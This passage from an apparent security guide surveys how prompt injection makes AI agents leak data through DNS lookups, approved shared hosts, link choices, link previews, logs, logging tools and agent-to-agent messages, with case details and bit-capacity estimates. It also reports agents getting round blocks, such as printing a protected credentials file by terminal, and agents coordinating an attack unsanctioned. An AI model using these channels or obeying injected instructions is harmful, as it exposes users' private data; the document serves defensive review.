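The simplest remedy is to give the sandbox no resolver. Much of the code that agents write, such as a script that adds up a spreadsheet, needs no network. If the code needs a few outside services, a proxy outside the sandbox can check each name against an allowlist and look it up only if it is listed. The check has to come before the lookup, since a proxy alone is not enough and Claude's sandbox had one too.

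The proxy then has to interpret domain names correctly. Хакер's *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (2026) describes a flaw in a sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025. The proxy could approve a name as part of a permitted domain, while the operating system read it as a different name and connected to the attacker. Anthropic fixed the flaw in spring 2026. According to the researcher Aonan Guan, it had affected every version since the sandbox's release.

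A filtering resolver looks up most names but refuses those that look like encoded data or belong to a domain on a list of hostile ones. AWS recommended a DNS firewall of this kind to customers who used VPC mode. It interferes little with ordinary work, but an attacker may evade it by registering a new, unlisted domain or using shorter names. If the filter refused any name with more than 20 characters of encoded data, the 10,000-byte file would need 800 lookups, which an administrator might notice, but the 40-byte key would need only four. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its own agents had got past DNS filtering during a training run.

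A lookup allowlist refuses every name not on it. It is much stronger than a filter because it blocks the attacker's domain, however new or harmless it looks, so the query never reaches the attacker's server. Made-up subdomains of a permitted domain, as in Trail of Bits' test with Wikipedia, can still carry data to an attacker who can intercept the lookup. A list of exact names, with no wildcards for subdomains, would stop this too.

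For a code sandbox, a filter is the weakest choice, useful mainly for its logs or where nobody can say in advance which names the code will need. Designers have to retest whichever remedy they choose after each change to the system. Zenity confirmed on December 12, 2025, that Anthropic had closed the DNS channel in Claude's sandbox. When Zenity repeated the test months later, lookups were getting out again because a newer deployment had reintroduced the flaw. Zenity reported this on May 29, 2026, and learned that another researcher had already reported it. Zenity's account gives no date for a second fix. Automatically looking up a single test name with every release would have caught the change.

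AWS's fix for AgentCore works like an allowlist for DNS lookups, with S3 as the permitted service. Sonrai then tested S3 and found that code in the sandbox could read and write buckets belonging to other organisations, even without a role. An attacker could set up a bucket and have the code write data to it, which allows far larger transfers than DNS does. Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intended the sandbox to have access to S3 and cannot know which buckets each customer needs. Customers can name the permitted buckets themselves, but only in VPC mode, which takes more work to set up than Sandbox mode.

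## Leaks through approved destinations: Claude Cowork, Claude's web fetch and Notion

Code in AgentCore's sandbox could reach other organisations' storage because AWS had permitted the whole storage service. Many allowlists have this weakness because an entry usually names a host, which may serve millions of customers, and an attacker can be one of them. Some hosts also publish information about the requests they receive, such as a file's download count. Unlike the expired domain on Salesforce's list, a shared host can leak data while the intended company still owns it.

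An arrow that ends at a domain name is therefore incomplete. The reviewer should follow it to the account that receives the data and note who else can see that a request arrived.

### Claude Cowork: the attacker's account at Anthropic

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger looked at "Package managers only", the default network setting of Claude's code sandbox. The first host on its list of allowed destinations was Anthropic's API, which other programs use to access its models, although the setting's name suggests that code can only download software. Rehberger's report, *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how data could leave through the API.

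Each API request includes a key that identifies an account, and customers can use the API to upload files. If injected instructions supply the attacker's key, Anthropic's servers store the uploaded file in the attacker's account. A file could be up to 30 MB, which is 3,750 times the 8,000 bytes that an image URL can carry.

The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, until Rehberger mixed in a lot of harmless code. He reported the flaw on October 25, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its bug programme. Five days later, the company confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

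The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that does office tasks with the files on a user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a demonstration in which a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, uploads a document found online and asks Cowork to analyse the folder. Instructions hidden in the uploaded document make Cowork upload the largest file it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, and Cowork never asked for approval.

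PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, sent out customer records by the same route.

It is unclear when Anthropic closed the route. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. According to Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a blog post and not a strong source, the update came in mid-February and was only a partial fix. The security company Oasis also used the file-upload route in a chain of flaws it named Claudy Day. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that when Oasis published its findings, Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection but was still working on the other flaws.

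Removing Anthropic's API from the list would close the route but also break any code that needs the API. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A filter that checks host names can't enforce this, because the key travels inside the encrypted request. One solution would be a proxy outside the sandbox that removes any key the code supplies and inserts the user's own. An uploaded file could then go only to the user's account.

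The reviewer should draw two arrows to Anthropic's API on the diagram, one to the user's account and one to other people's accounts, which the designers probably hadn't considered.

### Google Antigravity: a public request logger

Antigravity is Google's code editor, in which agents running the company's Gemini model write and test software. Its browser tool's default allowlist included webhook.site, where anyone can create a web address and read every request sent to it. Programmers use the site to check what their software is sending, but an attacker can use it to log requests without setting up a server.

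PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, from November 2025, describes a programmer who asks Antigravity to follow an integration guide found online. Instructions hidden in the guide make the agent collect code and cloud credentials, put them in a webhook.site URL and have a browser sub-agent open that URL. The attack needed the browser tool, which users had to enable, but PromptArmor says it found three other leaks that did not need the tool.

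The agent also got past a restriction on a private store. Programmers often keep credentials in files that they exclude from version control, and Antigravity's file reader could not open such files by default. After the file reader failed to open one, the agent printed it with a terminal command.

Google responded mainly by warning users about data exfiltration when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor decided not to report the flaw privately because Google already knew about the risk. Willison noted at the time that Google's page for security researchers listed exfiltration through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

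The recommended settings did little to support the warning, because they let the agent decide when to ask for a review, and the product encouraged users to run several agents in the background. According to Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, webhook.site was still on the default list in March 2026. In June, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another leak from Antigravity, this time through displayed images.

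A reviewer could find the webhook.site entry without an attack, by reading the list and checking who can see requests to each host. For webhook.site, that information is on the site's home page.

### Forms and download counters

Other shared hosts are harder to recognise because they aren't mainly meant for publishing requests. In January 2026, Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, fixed a leak through docs.google.com. Willison explains that Superhuman's content security policy allowed pictures from that host, which also serves Google Forms. A form can accept an answer in a web address, so when the user's browser requested the supposed picture, it submitted private data to the attacker's form on Google's server.

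Claude Code's web fetch tool pre-approved all of huggingface.co, the site of Hugging Face, where people publish AI models, according to *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The tool would fetch any file there without asking the developer, including files in an attacker's repository.

The attacker could not read Hugging Face's server logs, but the site counts each fetch as a download. Injected instructions can give each file a meaning, and an attacker can tell which files the agent fetched by comparing the counts before and after. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. The database published the entry on June 23, 2026.

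In Kemmerer's matrix, the download count would have its own row, because the session can change it and an outsider can read it. Permitting only certain repositories would stop the agent from fetching an attacker's files, but outsiders could still read the permitted repositories' download counts. An attacker could try to signal through those counts, though other people's downloads would add noise if the repository was popular.

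### Notion: a search query as a message

An allowlist may also cover only some of a product's outbound channels. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its network restrictions, so a reviewer has to examine these tools separately.

Notion is a workspace for documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that could read a team's pages and search the web. A day after the release, Willison described an attack by Abi Raghuram that began with a PDF containing hidden white text. When a user asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions in the hidden text to read the team's client list and collect the companies' names and what each paid per year. The agent then put this data in a web address on the attacker's site and submitted the address as a search query.

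Notion's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. The agent could send the client list to the attacker's server by submitting the address as a query, even though the tool did not appear to send data.

The supplier assistant's diagram, as revised after Trail of Bits' tests, showed search queries reaching the search company and the owners of pages in the results. Queries to a search tool like Notion's can reach the operator of any web server. A reviewer may not be able to tell this from a tool's name and description, but can test for it by searching for an address on a test server and checking whether a request arrives.

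Willison suggested that Notion stop the search tool from accepting addresses, which would close this channel without affecting ordinary searches. An attacker could still try the method Trail of Bits used with Google, which was to search for private data alongside very rare words. Willison's post mentions no response from Notion and no fix.

### Claude's web fetch: spelling with links

Anthropic had anticipated leaks through web addresses when it released its web fetch tool in September 2025. Willison's *Claude API* quotes documentation that warns developers about exfiltration and says Claude is not allowed to construct addresses. The tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Anthropic's search tool had returned it (Willison, 2026). An instruction to add the user's secrets to an attacker's address would therefore fail, even if the model tried to obey.

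However, the tool could open links on pages it had already fetched, which let Claude browse a site with several pages. The researcher Ayush Paul used this ability to get data out, and published the attack, called the Memory Heist, on July 9, 2026.

White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) summarises the method. Paul built a site that showed people a coffee shop's home page. When Claude requested the same address, the server recognised it from the label the tool attached to its requests and returned a fake security check. The check asked Claude to identify its user by following one link for each letter. Each link led to another page of letters, and Paul's server log recorded the path.

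Claude followed the links until it had spelled out Paul's full name, employer and home town. It had the name and employer from its memory of earlier conversations, but Paul had never told it the town. Claude inferred Charlotte from Queen City Hacks, a hackathon Paul had started at school, because Queen City is a nickname for Charlotte. A reviewer who lists the private facts in a store should also consider that the model can send conclusions it draws from them.

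Claude's choice of links revealed the private information, even though every address it opened was already on a page and contained nothing private when Paul's server wrote it.

Anthropic closed the route by removing the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched, so it can open only addresses from the user or the search tool. According to Willison, Anthropic had made the change by July 15 and paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Claude can no longer work through a long manual unless the user or a search supplies the address of each page.

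Claude can still choose among the addresses that the search tool returns. An attacker with pages in several of the results could learn something from which one Claude opened. But getting several pages into the same results is much harder than putting 27 links on a page, and each new choice would need another search.

### How much a choice of link can carry

Suppose a page has n links and the agent follows one. The site's owner can tell n different outcomes apart, so the choice can carry log₂(n) bits. If the agent makes k such choices in a row, there are nᵏ possible sequences, which can carry

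log₂(nᵏ) = k × log₂(n) bits.

Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice could carry log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits. dyb estimates in *The Read-Only Lie* that the name, employer and town came to about 30 characters, which gives 30 × log₂(27) ≈ 143 bits.

This is an upper limit because names are partly predictable. After "charlott", for example, the last letter adds almost no information. But about 33 bits are enough to give every living person a different number, so an attacker can identify someone even through a channel this small.

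The attacker needs fewer requests when each page has more links. The table shows how many requests it would take to leak the same 30 characters with the most efficient code.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for 30 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 143 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 30 |
| 37 | 5.21 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 11 |

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduces the attack with 37 links per page, one for each letter and digit and one for the hyphen. The lab's test agent leaked an API key at one or two seconds per character, so a 40-character key would take 40 to 80 seconds. The lab had told its agent to follow instructions on web pages, so the test shows how fast the channel is but not how easily a commercial agent would fall for the attack.

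dyb suggests looking for a series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's version. But the attacker writes the addresses and could give each page an unrelated name, so a limit on the number of requests to an unfamiliar site would be harder to evade.

dyb also proposes letting the agent follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. This would stop an attacker's page in a set of search results from leading the agent through a maze of links. It would not have stopped Paul's attack if the user had supplied the coffee shop's address, as a person asking for a summary normally would.

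### OpenAI's rule for opening links

OpenAI had dealt with the same channel in ChatGPT a few months earlier. After a previous leak, it had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes getting round this with an email containing a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened the addresses in the order that spelled out the private data. Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

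A month later, on January 28, 2026, OpenAI explained its general rule for web addresses. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), it works as follows:

1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
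3. If the address is there, the agent can fetch it without asking.
4. If it is not, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses a technical paper that accompanied the post. It says ChatGPT also seems to accept any address the user has typed into the chat.

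OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found two problems with it. A permitted site may forward a request elsewhere, as Teams and Bing did for Copilot, and a short list produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. The security company Tenable had found the first problem in an earlier version of ChatGPT's link check, which accepted Bing's search-result links even though they forwarded the browser to other sites.

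The rule instead depends on whether the address existed independently of the conversation. Suppose a hostile PDF contains an instruction for the supplier assistant to open an address ending in a rival's price of 412 dollars. If the model has just composed that address, the crawler is very unlikely to have found it, and the assistant can't open it automatically. The check doesn't depend on recognising that the price is private or that the PDF is hostile.

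OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The rule does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, or that browsing is otherwise safe. A user can also ignore the warning and open the link.

### Choosing among public addresses

The choice among public addresses can still carry information. The hostile supplier could publish 1,000 pages in advance, one for each price from 1 to 1,000 dollars, and wait for the crawler to index them. The supplier would include an instruction in the PDF for the assistant to open the page matching the rival's price. The address is public and contains nothing from the conversation, but a visit to page 412 would show the supplier that the rival's price is 412 dollars.

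Rehberger described a version of this in 2023 that used one address per character, and he says OpenAI's paper acknowledges it. An attacker who owns a large blog may not need to publish new pages, because the blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit. With thousands of pages, each visit could stand for a whole word.

Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or storing the first response and reusing it. The attacker's server would then miss any repeat of a letter. This would defeat the simplest code, but an attacker could instead encode data in the order of the visits. If the agent opens 36 pages once each, the 36! possible orders can encode log₂(36!), or about 138 bits. That is almost as much as the 30 characters in Paul's attack, although a model might struggle to follow such a complex code. Radware used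 an easier method, with a separate address for each character at each position in the message. For 30 characters, this would take 36 × 30 = 1,080 pages.

OpenAI's rule still makes an attack considerably harder. An attacker can no longer receive a whole document in one request, has to get pages indexed beforehand, and needs the model to follow a code over several visits without a mistake. This may be enough to protect a long contract, but a single visit may reveal a price, a diagnosis or the answer to a yes-or-no question. A reviewer should therefore keep the arrow from web fetch to outside sites on the diagram and label it with roughly how many bits it can carry. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode restricts outbound requests further.

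The rule also protects only the parts of a product that apply it. Rehberger found that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the link check, and he warns that OpenAI developers may not know they need to use the new one. A reviewer should repeat the test in every app and for every feature that can load a web address.

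## Leaks through notifications, link previews and logs

ChatGPT's link check covers only requests that ChatGPT makes. An agent can also write an address or a picture into a message, a chat channel or a log, and another program may request it later. These places usually belong to the user or the company, so a reviewer may end the diagram's arrow there. In one of the ReLeak chains, a Microsoft service visited the addresses in files that Copilot had saved to OneDrive. Messages and logs can leak in the same way, and nearly every agent produces at least a log.

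### Copilot Cowork: messages to the user's own inbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends email, posts in Teams and edits documents with the permissions of the user who started it. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), it runs in Microsoft's cloud, mostly on Anthropic's models, and is a different product from Claude Cowork.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent would ask permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an exception for messages to the user. The agent sent these immediately, and users had no setting to change this. The messages could leak data even though only the user received them, because they could include images from outside servers. Opening a message sent those servers whatever data the agent had put in the image URLs.

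PromptArmor's attack began with a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, which users often find online. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent loaded the skill, where it read that a service could create previews of the documents. The agent fetched a download link for each document, put the links in image URLs and sent the user the images in a Teams message. The attacker received the links when the user opened Teams. The agent's activity log showed that it had used Teams but not what the message contained.

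The links were pre-authenticated, so anyone who had one could download the file without logging in. A long financial report would not fit in an image URL, but a link to it would, and the attacker could then download the report directly from Microsoft's storage. The number of bits a channel can carry is therefore a poor guide to the harm when those bits are a link or a password. The diagram also needs an arrow from the file store to the attacker that bypasses both the agent and the user's computer.

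The attack worked in all five trials. This doesn't show that it always works, since an attack with a true success rate of 55% would succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty, but an attacker would not need it to work every time. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked more files than the automatic setting, which switched between that model and a smaller one, because it searched for recent documents more thoroughly. A user could also schedule the review to run regularly, and the skill would then collect new links each time.

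Willison (2026) wrote about the attack on May 26. PromptArmor presents it as a risk in the product's design, not a specific bug, because each feature is harmless by itself. Its report includes no reply from Microsoft and no fix.

Administrators can block downloads from a SharePoint site or of files with a particular sensitivity label. Copilot can then still use the files' contents but can't obtain download links. The block also heavily restricts users, who can view the files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. It leaves the picture channel open, so the agent could still send out short passages it had read. PromptArmor's guide advises companies to stop users from choosing "Don't ask again" for emails and Teams posts, but this doesn't affect messages the agent sends without asking.

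The attack also changes the supplier assistant's diagram. A reviewer can now rule out sent mail as a leak only if the assistant writes to no one but the buyer and the buyer's mail program loads nothing from outside servers.

A later flaw in Copilot Cowork leaked data through a different intermediary, a service that copied files between the agent's sandbox and Microsoft's storage. The sandbox was supposed to block network access, but the service ran outside it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains that the service accepted any web address as the source of a file. A script in a malicious skill could make the service fetch commands from the attacker's server, then send back the results in the address of another request. The script kept running after the user clicked the stop button, so the leak could continue after the agent's turn ended.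 PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had mitigated the problem.

### What a notification reveals

A message to the user often triggers a phone notification, which may show the message's opening words on the lock screen. The text may also pass through Apple's or Google's servers on its way to the phone. If the supplier assistant's summary began with the lowest offer, anyone near the buyer's phone could read the price, even without a prompt injection.

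The harness could instead send a fixed text, such as "Your summary is ready", and show the details only in the app. An onlooker would still see when the notification arrived, which would reveal a changed delivery date if the assistant sent notifications only for such changes. Sending one at the same time every morning, whether or not anything had changed, would remove this signal.

### How a link preview sends data

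Many chat apps show a small card under a link, with the page's title, a description and a picture. Programmers call this unfurling. In Slack, a chat service for workplaces, it works as follows:

1. A user or an app posts a message containing a web address.
2. Slack's server requests the page at that address.
3. The page's server returns the page, and its log keeps the full address.
4. Slack displays the card.

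If an agent posts a link with private data in the address, the data leaves when the messaging app requests that address to build a preview. Slack builds previews by default for all links that users and apps post, according to its documentation, quoted in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*.

The request comes from Slack's server, so a content security policy in the user's browser or a firewall around the agent can't stop it. A Slack post can also leak data even if nobody looks at the channel, whereas the Copilot Cowork attack had to wait for the user to open Teams.

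### The Slack connector

Anthropic published a sample Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that let agents read and post Slack messages. A company could restrict the server to posting in a single private channel. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* points out that users might then think it safe to let the agent post without approval, since only the channel's members would see the messages.

In one test, Claude Desktop summarised a document containing injected instructions, which led it to copy the last message from one Slack channel into a link and post the link in a different, private channel. When Slack requested the link to generate a preview, the request delivered the message to the researcher's web server. In another test, invisible characters in a source file led Claude Code to post a link containing secrets from a settings file. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic does not consider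 it a vulnerability that its models follow instructions written in invisible characters.

The researcher reported the leak on May 27, 2025, and Anthropic archived the connector two days later, though it is unclear whether the report prompted this. Anthropic did not plan to patch the connector, which people were still downloading more than 14,000 times a week. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the researcher scored it 7.5. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default installations as affected.

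Anyone still using the connector can stop Slack from previewing links and media in its messages by adding two settings to the code that posts them. Data can still leak if a reader clicks a link.

### Tests of other messaging apps

PromptArmor tested this more widely in 2026 by inviting the public to try their own agents. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a test site that logged preview requests and any data in them. Participants could report which agent and app had produced a request, or that no preview had appeared.

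OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can message through chat apps, leaked data through Telegram with its default settings. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with agents built in Copilot Studio. The fullest list comes from a weaker secondary source, Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*:

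| App | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Exposed with Copilot Studio |
| Slack | Exposed with Cursor, safer with Claude |
| Telegram | Exposed |
| Discord | Exposed |
| Snapchat | Exposed |
| WhatsApp | Safer with OpenClaw |
| Signal | Safer with OpenClaw |

Slack appeared in both leaking and safer combinations of agent and app. So did OpenClaw, which leaked through Telegram but was safer in WhatsApp and Signal. A reviewer therefore has to test each combination. The participants chose what to test and reported their own results, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, and a different configuration could give a different result.

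PromptArmor found that turning off Telegram link previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the data leak. It argues that messaging companies should let developers control previews, ideally for each channel, and that agent developers should use these controls. OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's link rule gives link previews as an example of a request that a user may never notice.

### Secrets that log readers can see

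Logs can leak data in three ways. The simplest is that someone reads a secret in the log itself. An agent's log can contain many copies of one secret, because each request to the model includes the whole conversation. If the third of 30 steps returns a password, the next 27 requests all contain it unless the harness condenses or edits the conversation. Removing the original tool result from the log would leave the other copies.

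Error messages and commands can also contain secrets. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) withheld the raw records of their experiments in *Log-To-Leak*, a study of agents and logging tools, because the records might have exposed credentials or other sensitive data.

Screenshots are also records that can leak data. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that AI agents had left screenshots containing companies' sensitive data in the open. A filter that searches text logs for passwords would miss a password in a screenshot.

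### Telemetry and a hostile logging tool

The second route is telemetry, the records that a program sends to whoever monitors it. Some companies send their requests to AI models through a gateway called Portkey, which can pass the requests and replies to a service from the security company CrowdStrike. The service checks them against the customer's rules. The customer can choose to log the full prompts and replies or only metadata, such as the time of each request. Because the service checks content, a reviewer should assume that the content reaches CrowdStrike even when the customer logs only metadata.

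The customer has chosen to send these records, so sending them is not a flaw. The supplier still belongs on the diagram as an external entity, with a note of what it receives and how long it keeps the data. Telemetry is what Lampson calls a legitimate channel, like the bill for a service.

An attacker can also pose as the supplier of a logging tool. Hu and colleagues studied a scenario in which a user connects an agent to two MCP servers, a useful one such as GitHub's and one that an attacker runs. The attacker's server offers a logging tool, and the description of another tool on that server includes an instruction to call the logging tool before replying. The description presents this step as mandatory and gives a reason such as compliance. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker receives the user's request, the name of the useful server, its response and the agent's reply.

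The researchers tested four models on 555 tasks across five useful servers. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the logging tool after its last legitimate tool call and just before its reply. For successful attacks, they also measured how many of the four pieces of information arrived accurately.

| Model | Successful attacks, by server | Information that arrived accurately |
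|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% to 86.0% | 81.6% to 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% to 100% | 76.6% to 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 93.5% to 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% to 95.2% | 80.2% to 94.1% |

GPT-5's results cover only three servers, because its tool calls were invalid on the other two. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist the attack better. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers tried only one configuration of each.

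In 16 of the 18 working combinations of model and server, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who judged the agent by its answers would usually notice nothing wrong.

Filtering the tool descriptions worked badly. One detector marked all 100 malicious descriptions as safe. Another flagged 91 of them but also 136 of 159 harmless ones, or 85.5%. If 1% of descriptions were malicious, a flag from this detector would raise the probability to only

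0.01 × 0.91 / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.855) ≈ 1.06%.

The likely reason is that harmless descriptions also tell the model when and how to use a tool. Hu and colleagues propose that the harness instead require separate permission when a call would send one server's data to another. They did not test this, but it has the advantage of depending on where the data goes rather than on how the attacker words the description.

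A reviewer should draw the arrow from any logging tool to whoever runs its server. An attack through a hostile logging server works only if the user connects the server and the harness allows the call without separate approval, so checking either condition could prevent it.

### OpenAI's log viewer: a blocked reply that leaked later

The third route is a log viewer that renders images in a model's output. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates it with a hypothetical tool that helps banks check customers' identities. The tool combined customers' personal details with web content that contained injected instructions. The model's reply included an image URL containing a customer's details. A second model flagged the reply, and the tool never displayed it.

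Although the safeguard had worked in the tool, the reply was still in OpenAI's log. When a developer opened the log to see why the second model had flagged the reply, OpenAI's viewer displayed the picture, and the developer's browser sent the customer's details to the attacker.

Other safeguards have the same gap. A developer might remove pictures from replies or show them as plain text, but the log still contains the original. A reply can look strangely empty without its picture, and a user may mark it as bad, which can also lead a developer to open the log. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's preview pages for testing new assistants and agents loaded pictures in the same way.

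PromptArmor reported the flaw on November 17, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. After four follow-ups, the report was closed on December 4 as "Not applicable", before OpenAI had seen it. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026, saying a fix was under way. PromptArmor gives no completion date for the fix.

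Google had also declined a report of this kind. In November 2025, Willison quoted a researcher who had shown that pictures could leak data from Antigravity, and who said Google had classed this as "intended behavior". Such replies make some sense if the vendor considers only its own component, since a viewer that shows pictures is working as designed. But a vendor is unlikely to remove a feature it considers correct, so a reviewer has reason to keep the arrow on the diagram.

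A log viewer can avoid this leak by showing model output as plain text. Developers lose little, and they can see the exact address the model wrote.

### Arrows to add to the diagram

The supplier assistant's original table had one row for logs and none for a team chat. Suppose the buyer's company now sends telemetry to a supplier, uses a viewer that loads pictures, and lets the assistant post in a private chat channel. The reviewer would need these arrows:

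| What the session writes | Where the arrow seems to end | Next arrow | When data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the buyer | Buyer's inbox | Mail program to the server of any picture | When the buyer opens it |
| Notification | Buyer's phone | Screen to anyone nearby | When it appears |
| Download link | The message containing it | Shared drive to anyone with the link | When they use it |
| Chat post | Private channel | Chat service to the linked site | Soon after posting |
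| Log entry | Company's log | Log to staff and contractors | When they read it |
| Telemetry | Monitoring software | Harness to the supplier | Usually during the session |
| Logged reply with a picture | Company's log | Developer's browser to the picture's server | When a developer opens it, perhaps days later |

The single log channel becomes three: people who read the log, the telemetry supplier, and the server that hosts any image in the log. The chat adds two more channels, its members and the owners of linked sites. The total rises from 9 channels to 13, so the number of candidate leak paths rises from 108 to 156 (3 × 4 × 13).

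To test the last row, the reviewer can include an image hosted on a test server in a reply, have the application block it, and then open the record in every program that staff use to read logs. Watching the network only while the agent runs would miss this leak, because the log-reading program requests the image after the harness has discarded the context.

A log entry can leak data for as long as the company keeps it. If the company stores logs for a year, an entry that was harmless as plain text in January can leak data in June after someone installs a new viewer. The reviewer should note on the diagram how long the company keeps each log, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the software that displays it.

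## Leaks through tools and other agents

A log entry can leak data after a session ends if another program opens it. Another agent can also leak data by reading a message, file or memory, and it may have network access that the first agent lacked. The supplier assistant's table had one row for sub-agents, which listed the observers as "anyone who can observe what the sub-agent does". To identify them, the reviewer has to extend the diagram to every tool, sub-agent, memory store and shared file that receives the session's output, and then to whatever reads from those.

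### A reader and a publisher

Suppose the buyer's company splits the assistant's work between two agents, a reader and a publisher. The reader can open the shared drive, which holds rival offers as well as suppliers' PDFs, but it has no network access. The publisher has network access but no file access. Each morning the reader sends the publisher a short update on deliveries, and the publisher posts it on a web portal where suppliers can read it and leave comments.

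A reviewer who checks each agent separately finds no leak paths:

| | Reader | Publisher | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted sources | 1 (PDFs) | 1 (portal comments) | 2 |
| Private stores | 1 (shared drive) | 0 | 1 |
| Outbound channels | 0 | 1 (portal posts) | 1 |
| Candidate leak paths | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |

One path starts with a hostile PDF containing an instruction for the reader to add a rival's price to the update, which the publisher then posts as part of its normal work. The other starts with a comment on the portal containing an instruction for the publisher to ask the reader for the price. The second path works only if the publisher can send messages to the reader. Otherwise, the comment can affect only what the publisher does with text it already has.

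The separate checks of the reader and publisher agents each stopped at the other agent, so neither counted the update that the reader sends to the publisher. This update is an outbound channel for the reader. It is also a private store for the publisher, because it may contain anything the reader has opened. Counting it would have raised the number of outbound channels in the reader's diagram, and of private stores in the publisher's, from zero to one.

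Two tools can form the same kind of pair. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case, first reported by Snyk Labs, in which one MCP server fetched web pages and another converted local files to text. Instructions hidden in a page made the agent read a local file with the conversion server and send it out through the fetch server. A review of either server alone would have missed this leak.

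*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared supercomputers, points out that a leak may consist of several ordinary-looking actions by different agents, so nobody can detect it by reading each agent's log separately. Tools such as *SafeFlow* (2026) trace these flows by combining the agents' messages into one graph, but precise tracking through a model's output remains difficult, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

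### How much a message can carry

If the message is the only connection between the two agents, its size limits the leak. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for running many agents, works this out for a private agent that can read a project's source code and a researcher agent that can search the web. Let S be the source code, M all the messages from the private agent, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information. If the private agent's messages always total k bytes, then

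I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The first term is how much someone who already knows the public information can learn about the code from the researcher's traffic. It can't exceed what the messages reveal about the code, because the researcher has no other source of information about it. The messages total k bytes, so they reveal at most 8k bits.

With a fixed 100-byte daily update, the reader could leak at most 800 bits a day, which is still enough for five 20-character passwords. This limit holds however many web requests the publisher makes.

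The limit holds only if the reviewer has counted every connection, including any shared files and the length, timing and number of messages. *L3M* does not yet enforce a limit of this kind. Reviewers also need to test whether agents are isolated from each other rather than assume it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

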